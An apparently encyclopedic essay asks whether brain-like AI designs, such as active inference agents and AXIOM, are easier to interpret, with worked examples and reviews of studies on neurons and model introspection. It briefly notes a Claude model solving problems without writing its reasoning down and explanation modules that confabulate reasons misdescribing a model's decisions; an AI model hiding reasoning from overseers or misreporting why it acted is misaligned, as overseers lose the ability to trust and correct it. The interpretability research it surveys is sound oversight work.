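# Whether biological plausibility makes AI systems more interpretable

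## What "biologically plausible" and "interpretable" mean

In artificial intelligence, biological plausibility is how closely a system's parts, wiring, dynamics, learning rule or style of thinking match those of nervous systems. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can correctly work out how a system produces its outputs. Neuroscientists mostly use biological plausibility to judge models of the brain, and machine-learning researchers use interpretability to judge programs whose inner workings nobody wrote by hand. Some builders of brain-inspired AI hold that a system more like the brain is also easier to interpret.

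If they are right, that is a safety argument for building such systems. Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through layers of simple connected units. Training sets the strengths of the connections. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, traces many of the risks of generative AI to the resulting opacity. He argues that developers who do not understand a model's mechanisms cannot predict unintended harmful behaviour, and so struggle to rule it out. Reading what a model writes about its own reasoning helps less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning down. A system that is explainable by design, meaning that people can read its structure directly, might be worth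 having even if it performed somewhat worse.

Several groups say they have made AI systems more interpretable by borrowing from biology, or know how to do so. Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023), in *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, use a neuroscience theory in which an agent acts by consulting an explicit probability model of its world. They write that committing to such a model "dissolves the explainability problem". Others point to small networks with wiring modelled on a worm's. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue more generally for hardware that keeps computation local, as brains do. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists several routes to safer AI, including imitating the brain's architecture and, separately, using neuroscience's methods to read AI systems. The obvious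 worry is that resembling a brain may not make a system interpretable, since neuroscientists still cannot explain most of what brains do, even small brains with complete wiring maps.

### Five kinds of resemblance to a brain

A system can resemble a brain in its units, wiring, dynamics, or learning rule. Biological neurons communicate largely by spikes, which are brief all-or-nothing electrical pulses, whereas the units of an ordinary neural network pass on a number that roughly represents a firing rate. Wiring is which units connect to which, how sparsely, and in what layers or modules. Dynamics are how a unit's state changes over time under a given input. The learning rule is the procedure that adjusts the connections. A system can also share a style of thinking with people without containing anything neural, for example by building a causal model of a situation and reasoning from it.

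People use the same phrase for all five, and a system can easily have one without the others. *An Optimization Framework for Automated Assessment of Biological Plausibility of Spiking Neurons* (2026) defines plausibility by how single neurons behave over time. It leaves out how neurons are connected and the computation in dendrites, a neuron's branching input fibres. One criterion it describes, from the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, is whether a model neuron can reproduce 20 features that biologists have observed in real neurons. A model neuron could reproduce all 20 and still be part of a network whose connections don't resemble those of any brain.

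*Dendritic Localized Learning* (2025) sets three conditions for biologically plausible learning. The pathway that carries errors back must not need exact copies of the forward connection strengths. Each connection must adjust itself using only information available locally. The learning rule must not need separate phases for producing an answer and learning from it. Backpropagation, the standard training method, works backwards from an error to compute how much each connection contributed to it, and it violates all three conditions. Because the conditions cover only learning, a network whose units are nothing like biological neurons could meet them.

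Of the five, the learning rule has the weakest link to readability. It sets the connection strengths during training, but two networks with the same units and strengths are equally easy to read, whatever rule produced them. A brain-like rule might still help by tending to produce tidier networks, but someone would have to show that it does.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), an influential argument for human-like AI, treats "cognitive plausibility", or similarity to how people think, as a surer foundation than biological plausibility. It argues that claims about biological plausibility usually rest on stylised assumptions about the brain that are wrong in many details. Its example is backpropagation. Francis Crick objected in 1989 that the method seems to need information to travel backwards along the axon, a neuron's output fibre, but engineers kept using it and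 AI benefited.

Biological plausibility can be uncertain even within one family of models. In predictive coding, each layer of a network predicts the activity of another and learns from the errors. *Predictive Coding beyond Gaussian Distributions* (2022) extends the method to other kinds of probability distribution. It states that the original version has some biological plausibility, but that the extended version may have none at the level of neural circuits.

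Love (2020), in *Levels of biological plausibility*, would drop the term "biologically plausible" altogether. Love imagines two models of how people recognise objects. One learns by backpropagation and best fits recordings from the brain's visual pathway. The other fits those recordings poorly but learns by a rule that imitates the dendrites of one type of cortical neuron. Either could be called biologically plausible, and on Love's charitable reading the term means "fitting the data one values". More detailed checklists exist. Lieto (2022), in *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid*, reviews the roboticist Barbara Webb's seven dimensions and condenses them to three. Lieto also warns against inferring plausibility from performance, since AlphaGo plays Go at a superhuman level but explains nothing about how humans play it.

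Love's complaint is fair, but researchers can still study whether biological plausibility makes a network easier to read. They have to specify which biological property they mean. They can test the effect of sparse wiring, for example, but not of being "brain-like", which is too vague.

### What counts as reading a system

The other half of the question has the same trouble. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found papers using "interpretable" for several different ideas, often with no definition, and separated three senses of transparency:

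- Simulatability: a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output.
- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning algorithm, for instance well enough to prove that training will settle on a unique solution.

All three are still in use, though the last has changed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) describes it as the openness of the mathematical process that turns inputs into outputs. This is a much weaker requirement, because anyone with a copy of a neural network can inspect its arithmetic.

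A toy case helps here. Suppose a gardener wants a controller that decides each morning whether to water a flower bed, given three readings between 0 and 1: how dry the soil is, how hot the air is, and how much rain to expect. One version is a list of five rules, of which the controller applies the first that fits:

1. If rain is above 0.8, do not water.
2. If dryness is above 0.7, water.
3. If heat is above 0.8, water.
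4. If dryness is above 0.4 and heat is above 0.5, water.
5. Otherwise, do not water.

The other version is a network of five neurons, four that take in the readings and one that combines their results. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, a number set during training, and adds up the products. It then passes on its activation, which is the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Say one of the four has weights of 0.8 for dryness, 0.8 for heat and −1.2 for rain. On a dry, cool day with readings of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, its activation is 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.8. On a damp, hot day with readings of 0.1, 0.9 and 0, it is again 0.8. If the rain reading then rises to 1, the sum falls to −0.4 and the activation is 0.

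The network has only 16 weights, so a person can simulate it by hand, as they can the list. The list is more decomposable because each rule is a sentence about gardening, while an activation of 0.8 in the network could mean dry soil, hot air or some of each. If the gardener wrote the list, it is also more algorithmically transparent, because there was no learning algorithm to understand.

Much of the list's advantage comes from being short. Lipton notes that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also notes that a very large decision tree may need only a few steps to reach any one answer, so simulatability can be measured by the size of the model or by the work needed for each answer. A brain-like system could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

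Lipton adds in passing that humans have none of these forms of transparency. This is a problem for the thesis that brain-like systems are easier to interpret, because the human brain is the most biologically plausible system there is. Seet and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a mismatch between the functions that biological neurons compute and those that human mathematics describes well. They say local organisation is still useful, since doctors can change a patient's behaviour by stimulating one part of the brain. But this is evidence of control, which Seet and colleagues themselves separate from understanding. A doctor can produce a reliable effect without understanding the underlying computation. A faithful artificial copy of the neurons would have the same mismatch, because it would compute the same functions.

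People do offer explanations after the fact, which Lipton calls post-hoc. These can be useful without describing the mechanism. Lipton's example is a game-playing system in which one model chooses the actions and a second learns to produce the sort of explanation that human players had given. The second model's explanations may be plausible and still misdescribe why the first model acted. Similarly, a text generator added to the garden controller might report "the soil was dry" on a morning when the deciding factor was heat.

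Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, turn this into a standard. Researchers have found a model's mechanism only if their explanation reproduces the model's outputs through intermediate steps that match the steps inside the model. They also stress that researchers can inspect every weight of a neural network exactly and rerun any experiment on it perfectly, yet still do not understand the network as a whole. Albarracin and colleagues rest much of their case on "direct access" to an agent's beliefs. Such access is more useful than access to raw weights if the beliefs are in terms a person can follow, which access alone does not guarantee.

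### Neurons with several jobs

The neuron that reacts the same way to dry soil and hot air is a mild case of a polysemantic neuron, an artificial neuron that responds to several unrelated things. The best-known real example, a neuron in an image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

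The standard remedy is a sparse autoencoder, an added network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers record the model's activations on a large amount of text, then train the autoencoder to reconstruct each set of activations from as few features as possible. They look at which texts activate each feature, hoping that it stands for a single idea. The drawback is that they are studying an approximation of the model.

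In 2026 several groups returned to studying individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that a language model's own neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, makes the strongest claim in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts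 at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that the label "polysemantic" can depend on what one counts as a single concept. A gardener, for example, could say that dry soil and hot air both mean thirsty plants, so the toy neuron represents a single concept. The paper also says that some neurons really are polysemantic. The change still matters for brain-inspired AI, because its advocates usually contrast it with the ordinary network as a black box. Seet and colleagues treat superposition as an expected result of training densely connected networks, one that only a different architecture can remove. If ordinary neurons are mostly readable, the baseline that a brain-like design has to beat is higher than it was in 2023.

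### Three tests for a claim of readability

The property that makes a brain-like model readable may not be the biological one. Cammarata reports that almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image network, InceptionV1, were easy to interpret, but that 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. Engineers had introduced those improvements to help deep layers learn, not to imitate the brain. Seet and colleagues' evidence for local computation also comes largely from models that don't resemble a brain. These are decision trees, which check one input at a time, and generalised additive models, which compute a separate function of each input and add up the results. People can read both because few inputs interact. The fair comparison for a sparse, brain-like network that turns out to be readable is therefore an equally small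 and sparse network that isn't modelled on biology. For active inference, the readable property may be the labelling, which nervous systems lack. Albarracin and colleagues say that the factors in their models are "explicitly labeled".

Lipton asks anyone who claims a model is interpretable to define the term and then show that the model meets the definition. One way to do this is to test whether people can predict what the model will do. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) ran such tests on five methods of explaining a model's decisions, using text and tables of data. Only two clearly improved people's predictions, and each did so only under some conditions. Users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped, so a system that seems transparent to its users or designers may still be hard to predict. Tigges and colleagues ran a similar test on single neurons. They gave a judge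 model a written description of a neuron and asked it which passages would make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

A system that is readable when small may not stay readable as it grows. An additive model is easy to read while each input acts alone, but realistic problems need terms for combinations of inputs. Ten inputs have 45 possible pairs, and a thousand have 499,500. Seet and colleagues claim only that their localised designs could stay competitive on smaller datasets. The same concern applies to ordinary networks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons 23 open language models, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, must keep active on each token (a word or piece of a word) to predict text almost as well as before. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell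 from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so the number needed still rose.

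## Active inference: decisions read from a labelled model

Active inference is the neuroscience theory behind the claim that an explicit model of the world makes an AI system readable. Karl Friston and others developed it to explain perception and action in brains. An active inference agent can be an animal or a program. It has a generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes in the world produce its observations. The agent perceives by adjusting its beliefs to fit its observations, and it acts to bring about observations that the model treats as likely. A "belief" here is only a probability distribution, such as 82% that a door is open and 18% that it is closed.

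In the most explicit version of the theory, time moves in steps, and everything the agent can observe, infer or do comes from a fixed list. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics. The whole model fits into a few tables of probabilities, so a person can look up the numbers behind a decision.

### Five tables and a door

Suppose a delivery robot has to get through a door. The door is either open or closed, but the robot has only a sensor that reads "open" or "closed" and sometimes errs. At each step it can wait or push. Its generative model has five tables:

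| Table | What it holds | Entries for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | The sensor reads "open" with probability 0.9 if the door is open and 0.2 if it is closed |
| B | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Waiting changes nothing; pushing opens a closed door with probability 0.8 and leaves an open door open |
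| C | Preferences over observations | "Open" 0.99, "closed" 0.01 |
| D | Beliefs about the state at the start | Open 0.5, closed 0.5 |
| E | Habits: how probable each course of action is before the agent considers its consequences | Wait 0.5, push 0.5 |

Table C looks odd because it expresses preferences as probabilities. Active inference treats a reward as an observation like any other, and the agent prefers whatever it expects to observe. Parr and Pezzulo (2021), in *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference*, give the example of a mouse whose model assigns a high probability to finding cheese. The mouse acts to find cheese, so the high probability works as a preference. Their example of a habit is a diner who orders the same meal as on earlier visits.

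Each distribution in these tables is categorical. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that a categorical distribution directly assigns a probability to every possible case. This makes values easy to look up, but it also makes the tables large, since a model with 100 states and 100 observations needs 10,000 entries in A alone.

### From a sensor reading to an action

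The robot starts with the equal odds in D, and its sensor reads "open". Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(door open | "open") = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

In larger models the sum under the line can have too many terms to compute. Active inference agents therefore approximate the answer by searching for the belief, Q, that minimises a quantity called variational free energy:

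F = Σ Q(s) [ln Q(s) − ln P(o, s)]

The sum runs over the hidden states s. P(o, s) is the probability of the state and the observation o occurring together, which for the robot comes from A and D. The formula has a more intuitive form:

F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − Σ Q(s) ln P(o | s) = complexity − accuracy

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Complexity is how far the agent's belief has moved from its prior, P(s), and accuracy is how well the new belief accounts for the observation. If the robot ignored its sensor and kept its belief at 0.5, complexity would be zero but F would be 0.86. At 0.82, F reaches its minimum of 0.60, which equals −ln 0.55, the "surprise" of an "open" reading under the model.

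To act, the agent scores each policy π, which is a sequence of actions (here just one), by its expected free energy:

G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)] = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the distance between the observations that the agent predicts under the policy and those that it prefers. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so ambiguity is how uninformative the agent expects its observations to be. Switching on a light in a dark room reduces ambiguity, to take an example from Da Costa and colleagues. The agent then adds its habits to the score, in a formula that also appears in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025):

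P(π) = σ(ln E(π) − G(π))

The function σ, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For the robot, the numbers come out as follows:

| Action | Predicted chance of an "open" reading next | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Push | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.58 |

If the robot takes the more probable action, it pushes, and a person can trace why. Pushing scores better by 0.34, and lower risk accounts for 0.31 of that. The risk is lower because the robot still assigns a probability of 0.18 to the door being closed, because B gives pushing a 0.8 chance of opening a closed door, and because C strongly favours "open" readings. Anyone can check this explanation by changing an entry and recomputing. If pushing never opened a closed door, the two actions would tie. If E gave waiting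 a prior probability of 0.8, waiting would have a probability of 0.74, so the robot would wait, and the correct explanation would be habit.

*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) makes the same point about a model of visual decisions, where the choice of action is explicit in the tables because B predicts states, A turns them into outcomes and C scores them. In Lipton's terms, the robot is decomposable, because every number has its own meaning, and a person with a calculator can simulate it. Longer plans are harder to check. Choosing between two actions at each of ten steps gives 1,024 policies, and Da Costa and colleagues suggest that agents stop evaluating any policy that looks much worse than the best so far. An auditor would then also have to check which policies the agent dropped and why.

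### Where the meaning comes from

Renaming the door's two states s1 and s2 changes none of the numbers. The robot still arrives at 0.82 and pushes, but the explanation of its choice is now that it gave s2 a probability of 0.18. A reader can still work out the meaning from table A, because s1 is the state in which the sensor usually reads "open". If the observations and actions are renamed too, only arithmetic remains, and the reader is in much the same position as someone inspecting the weights of a neural network. The meaning came from the words the designer chose, not from minimising free energy.

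Labels can also become false. An agent can learn table A by counting how often each observation occurs with each inferred state. If someone remounts the robot's sensor so that it responds to a lamp in the corridor, the state named "open" may come to track whether the lamp is on as the counts accumulate, but its name will stay the same. Da Costa and colleagues note that an agent's hidden states may or may not exist in the outside world.

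Da Costa and colleagues separate active inference as a principle, which describes what any persisting system does, from active inference as a process theory, which is a hypothesis about how neurons do it. The process theory is the part that resembles a brain. In it, groups of neurons settle on a belief by gradually reducing free energy. Their average membrane voltage encodes the running total, and their average firing rate encodes the resulting probability. Synaptic strengths hold tables such as A. This may be a good account of the brain, but it doesn't make the robot more readable, because the robot reaches 0.82 whether simulated neurons or a calculator computes it.

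The tables are part of the partially observable Markov decision process, a standard tool in engineering and decision theory for modelling choices made under uncertainty about the present state. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) further separates them from the neuroscience by deriving perception and action in such models from a single divergence, without expected free energy or the free energy principle, the broader theory from which active inference usually starts. An engineer who had never heard of either could build the robot with the same labelled states and get nearly all of the same readability, so the biological part of the theory adds little to it.

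### An agent that explains itself

Albarracin and colleagues claim that a generative model dissolves the explainability problem "at one level" for readers fluent in such models. Several of the researchers work at VERSES, a company that builds AI on active inference. With those two qualifications, the claim is correct for the robot at the door.

They also want agents that can explain themselves to people who are not fluent. For this they borrow a three-level model of human introspection:

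- The bottom level forms beliefs about the world and chooses outward actions. For the robot, it would hold the 0.82 and the decision to push.
- The middle level takes those beliefs as its data and controls attention, for instance how much weight the robot gives to its sensor.
- The top level tracks where the agent's attention is, so that the system has a representation of its own attending.

Confusingly, this literature calls a process "transparent" when the agent looks through it and so cannot notice it, and "opaque" when the agent can examine it. Introspection therefore makes a process opaque to the agent, which is supposed to make the agent easier for its users to understand.

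Finally, a self-report interface, perhaps a large language model, would translate the agent's internal states into ordinary language. Albarracin and colleagues acknowledge that language models are black boxes. This resembles Lipton's game-playing system, in which one model acts and another produces the explanations. If the language model wrongly wrote that the robot pushed because the door looked damaged, a reader could find the error by checking the tables, but the interface is meant for people who cannot read them.

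The paper proposes a design but does not test it. It describes no working agent and no trial in which users tried to predict an agent's behaviour, and it leaves methods for auditing such systems to future research. It cites the simulation by Parr and Pezzulo as proof of concept for self-report.

In that simulation, an agent starts in the middle of a T-shaped maze. Either the left or the right arm holds a reward, and the other holds something unpleasant. Once the agent enters either of these arms, it cannot leave. The third arm contains a cue that shows where the reward is. After the maze, the agent is asked to explain its first or second move. Its generative model has a fast level for moves and words and a slow level that tracks the whole episode, including the agent's moves.

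The agent went to the cue, learned that the reward was on the right, and went right. When asked about the first move, it answered that it had gone to the cue to explore because it had not known where the reward was. When asked about the second, it answered that it had known where the reward was and had gone to get it. Both answers match the beliefs the simulation recorded at the time.

The agent's explanations were correct partly because Parr and Pezzulo had written the possible reasons into the model. If the slow level represents that the first move was to the cue and that the question is about that move, it predicts the words "did not know", "explored" and "the cue". The agent infers a reason from its memory of what it did, much as an observer might, without looking up the risk and ambiguity scores that drove the move.

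In a further simulation, Parr and Pezzulo skipped the maze and asked the agent to explain moves it had never made. Its first answer was incoherent. It said it had not known where the reward was, yet had gone straight to the left to find it there. The agent's own words then served as evidence about its past, and when asked again it gave a consistent story that it had guessed wrong. The model had no way to answer "I don't know". Parr and Pezzulo accept this and describe understanding as "constrained confabulation", an invented account that data keep roughly in line with the facts.

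### How well people report their own reasons

The simulated agent's false memories have a human counterpart. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people have little access to the processes behind their choices and mostly infer plausible reasons when they explain them. If so, an AI system that faithfully copied human introspection would have the same limitation.

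Experiments on choice blindness are the most vivid evidence. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first of them, in which people looked at pairs of female faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen picture and asked for their reasons, but in three of 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. Participants failed to notice 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some people justified their "choice" with features that only the rejected face had. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports no significant difference between the language people used to explain swapped and real choices, including how certain, specific and emotional it was.

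The result is less damning than it first seems. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people detect some of the swaps they do not report. The experiment also measures whether people notice a deception, which is not quite the same as knowing why they made a choice when nobody has deceived them.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested that more directly. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, which varied on nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting models to the choices. Across three studies, the average correlation between a person's reported and actual weights was 0.80, 0.86 and 0.57. Many people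 had used a single attribute, which is easy to report, but without them the figures were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were more accurate than observers who had seen all of their choices, which suggests they were doing more than inferring reasons from their own behaviour. They were less reliable about how they had combined the attributes.

So human introspection is only partly worth copying. People know a good deal about what mattered to them in deliberate choices, but they can also give confident reasons for choices they never made. Nothing in the three-level architecture would keep the self-knowledge and exclude the invented reasons, because the middle and top levels make inferences about the level below that can be wrong.

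### Direct access, and what language models show about it

An engineer can reply that software does not have to work this way. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes reflection, a feature of programming languages that lets a program obtain descriptions of the values it is using and act on them. The robot at the door could print its belief of 0.82 and the scores of 0.88 and 0.54 each time it acted. Such a log cannot contain made-up numbers, because it copies the ones that produced the action. It could still mislead readers if a label had become false, even though the program had accurate access to its values.

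Accurate self-report is hard for language models, which have no such log built in. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini with much the same method that Morris's group used on people. They trained the models to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. The training data included each character's choices but not the five randomly generated preference weights behind them. The weights that the models later reported correlated with those that guided their choices at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without this training could not guess the weights (0.10 and −0.01). After the models practised reporting the weights of half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

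Another 2025 debate concerned temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argued that a model which correctly inferred its own temperature had shown a minimal form of introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) set a stricter standard, requiring the model to do better than a different model that sees the same prompt and text. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), models asked for a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature whatever the real setting was, and an outside model could judge the temperature just as accurately.

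Researchers have also changed a model's internal state to see whether its report changes too. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the activation pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models, then asked the models whether they noticed an injected "thought". Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best, detecting and naming the concept about 20% of the time under the most favourable settings. Lindsey stresses that the models usually failed, and that they may have made up other details in their answers.

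Singh and colleagues doubt that even the successes show introspection. They added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept, but they left its activations unchanged. Two open models that could detect real injections often classified these trials as injections. Even when the models could answer that the prompt was the cause, they could not reliably tell the two cases apart. They may only have been detecting that something was unusual.

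Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, made the task harder to pass by such means. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model where it was. Three open models named the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, against 10% for guessing. Random patterns of the same strength did not produce this result, so strength cannot explain it. But false alarms were sometimes common. In one version of the task, Meta's Llama model correctly reported no injection in only 13% of the trials without one. Zou and colleagues also traced the reports to two small groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One group influenced whether the model reported a change, and the other helped select the position. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal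 anomaly as introspection if the report depends on it in the right way, whereas Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own states as such.

For reading a system, that dispute matters less than whether the system's reports draw on whatever drives its decisions. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) tests this by repeating the hidden-preference experiment on an open model with 32 billion parameters, saved at two points in training. At the earlier point, the model's choices already followed the target weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports of the weights it was using were poor (0.25). At the later point, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had received no training in reporting. The researchers then built 32 pairs of models from these two versions. In the models that reported accurately, choosing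 and reporting both relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. The inaccurate models seem to have learned the preferences in a part of the network that the reporting process could not access.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed, which seems right. For active inference, the results from Atkinson and colleagues are the most useful, because they favour the engineer's reply. Reports were accurate when they used the same internal information as the decision, and a designer can guarantee that shared source in an agent made of tables. The designer loses this guarantee if the report comes from a higher level that estimates the state of the lower one, or from a separate language model. A builder could test the finished interface as these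 researchers tested language models, by changing the robot's belief from 0.82 to 0.3 and checking whether the explanation changes too.

### Whose model is it?

So far, "generative model" has meant a piece of the robot's software, but much writing on active inference uses the term more loosely. According to *Forgetting ourselves in flow*, it follows from the free energy principle that anything that persists through time "can always be described" as having a generative model of its environment. Da Costa and colleagues apply the same scheme to a bacterium, treating the cell membrane as its senses and protein filaments as its means of action, though nobody expects a bacterium to contain a table of preferences.

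Bruineberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object to conflating the two uses. A Markov blanket is a set of variables through which all influence between the inside and outside of a system passes. It began as a property of statistical models. They argue that writers on active inference often treat it as a real boundary in the world, and that the mathematics alone does not justify this. They distinguish inference *with* a model, in which a scientist uses a model to learn about a system, from inference *within* a model, in which the system itself is supposed to be doing the inferring. A scientist can predict an animal's behaviour with tables A to E even if the animal contains nothing like them.

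This objection limits how much an active inference model can explain about an AI system. Albarracin and colleagues support their case by citing neuroscience, where researchers have usefully applied active inference to explain people's behaviour and neural activity in terms of underlying beliefs. But those researchers typically write the tables themselves and fit them to the data. The tables are readable because the researchers wrote them, and the brain remains as hard to read as before. Someone could likewise fit an active inference model to the behaviour of a large neural network and get a tidy set of beliefs and preferences, but this would be another post-hoc explanation and might be wrong about the mechanism.

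The objection does not apply to the robot, whose tables are in its memory and determine what it does. To test whether a model belongs to the agent or to the modeller, one can change an entry in C and see whether the agent's behaviour changes as the formulas predict. If the model is the modeller's, only the modeller's predictions will change.

### When neural networks replace the tables

Tables become too large when observations are rich. If the robot had a camera instead of its sensor, even a black-and-white picture of 10 by 10 pixels would have 2^100 possible versions, about 10^30, and table A would need an entry for each of them in every state. Deep active inference replaces the tables with trained neural networks. One network predicts the observation from a hidden state, as A did, another predicts the next state, as B did, and a third estimates the hidden state from the observations.

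Parr and Pezzulo cite an early example, Kai Ueltzhöffer's *Deep active inference* (2018). Its agent learned to solve the mountain car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The agent's generative model and its procedure for inferring hidden states were both neural networks, trained by minimising free energy. Its preferences were still explicit, because Ueltzhöffer set the goal by specifying which states the agent should expect to be in.

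Such an agent uses the same free energy formulas, so it remains partly readable. An auditor can still check how much of a policy's score comes from risk and how much from ambiguity. The preferences are also still readable if they concern something named, such as the car's position. Ueltzhöffer also sampled from the trained model to see what the agent expected to happen, which would not be possible with a purely reactive controller.

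Beliefs become harder to interpret here because the hidden state is typically a list of numbers that training has produced and no designer has named. The robot with a camera might represent the door, the light and its own angle to the wall as a mixture spread over all the numbers. Its states would be unlabelled, like those of the robot whose states became s1 and s2, but they would be mapped to observations by a neural network instead of a short table that someone could consult. Albarracin and colleagues describe direct access to beliefs as a feature of any active inference scheme, but in this one the access is to unlabelled activations, which developers of ordinary neural networks already have. Larger models of this kind have more such variables to name. AXIOM, a more recent system from VERSES, is meant to avoid the problem by learning its structure from experience while keeping that structure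 explicit.

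## AXIOM: a generative model that learns its own structure

AXIOM (Active eXpanding Inference with Object-centric Models) is an active inference agent that learns to play simple video games from pixels, without neural networks. It works out from experience how many objects a game contains, what kinds there are and how they move. Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025) write that people can interpret its variables directly, as colours, shapes and positions. AXIOM is therefore a good test of whether an explicit model stays readable when it is learned from images rather than written by hand.

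### From pixels to a prediction

Impact is a version of the arcade game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. AXIOM passes a frame from the game through four mixture models. A mixture model represents data as coming from several sources, called components. For example, it might represent a list of heights as coming from a group of children and a group of adults.

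| Mixture model | What it does | Maximum number of components |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | Groups pixels into objects | 32 |
| Identity | Sorts objects into types | 32 |
| Transition | Holds the rules by which objects move | 500 |
| Recurrent | Selects the rule that applies and predicts the reward | 5,000 |

The frame has 210 × 160 = 33,600 pixels, each described by two coordinates and three colour values. The slot model treats every object as a soft-edged blob of one colour and assigns each pixel to the blob that best accounts for it. This produces a list of objects with ten numbers each: two for position, three for colour, two for velocity, two for width and height, and one for how long the object has been out of sight. The list describes the whole frame in at most 320 numbers.

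The identity model assigns each object a type based only on its colour and size. In Explode, where the player catches falling bombs in a bucket, all the bombs have the same type, so whatever AXIOM learns from one bomb applies to the others.

The transition model contains linear rules, which compute an object's next state by adding up multiples of its current numbers. If the ball in Impact is at height 0.50 with a vertical velocity of −0.05, a rule for free flight adds the two to get a height of 0.45 and keeps the velocity the same. A rule for bouncing changes the velocity to 0.05. All objects share the same rules, and AXIOM represents a complicated path as a series of simple pieces. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes AXIOM as a hierarchical version of an existing statistical method, the recurrent switching linear dynamical system.

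The recurrent model selects which rule applies. Each of its components describes a kind of situation, including the object's type, position and velocity, the type and distance of the nearest other object, and the player's action. It also holds probabilities for the next rule and the reward. One component might describe a ball moving down just above the paddle and give the bouncing rule a high probability. Another might describe a ball at the bottom of the screen with no paddle nearby and predict a reward of −1. Including only the nearest other object keeps the components short, but it leaves AXIOM with no direct way to represent an event that depends on three objects at once.

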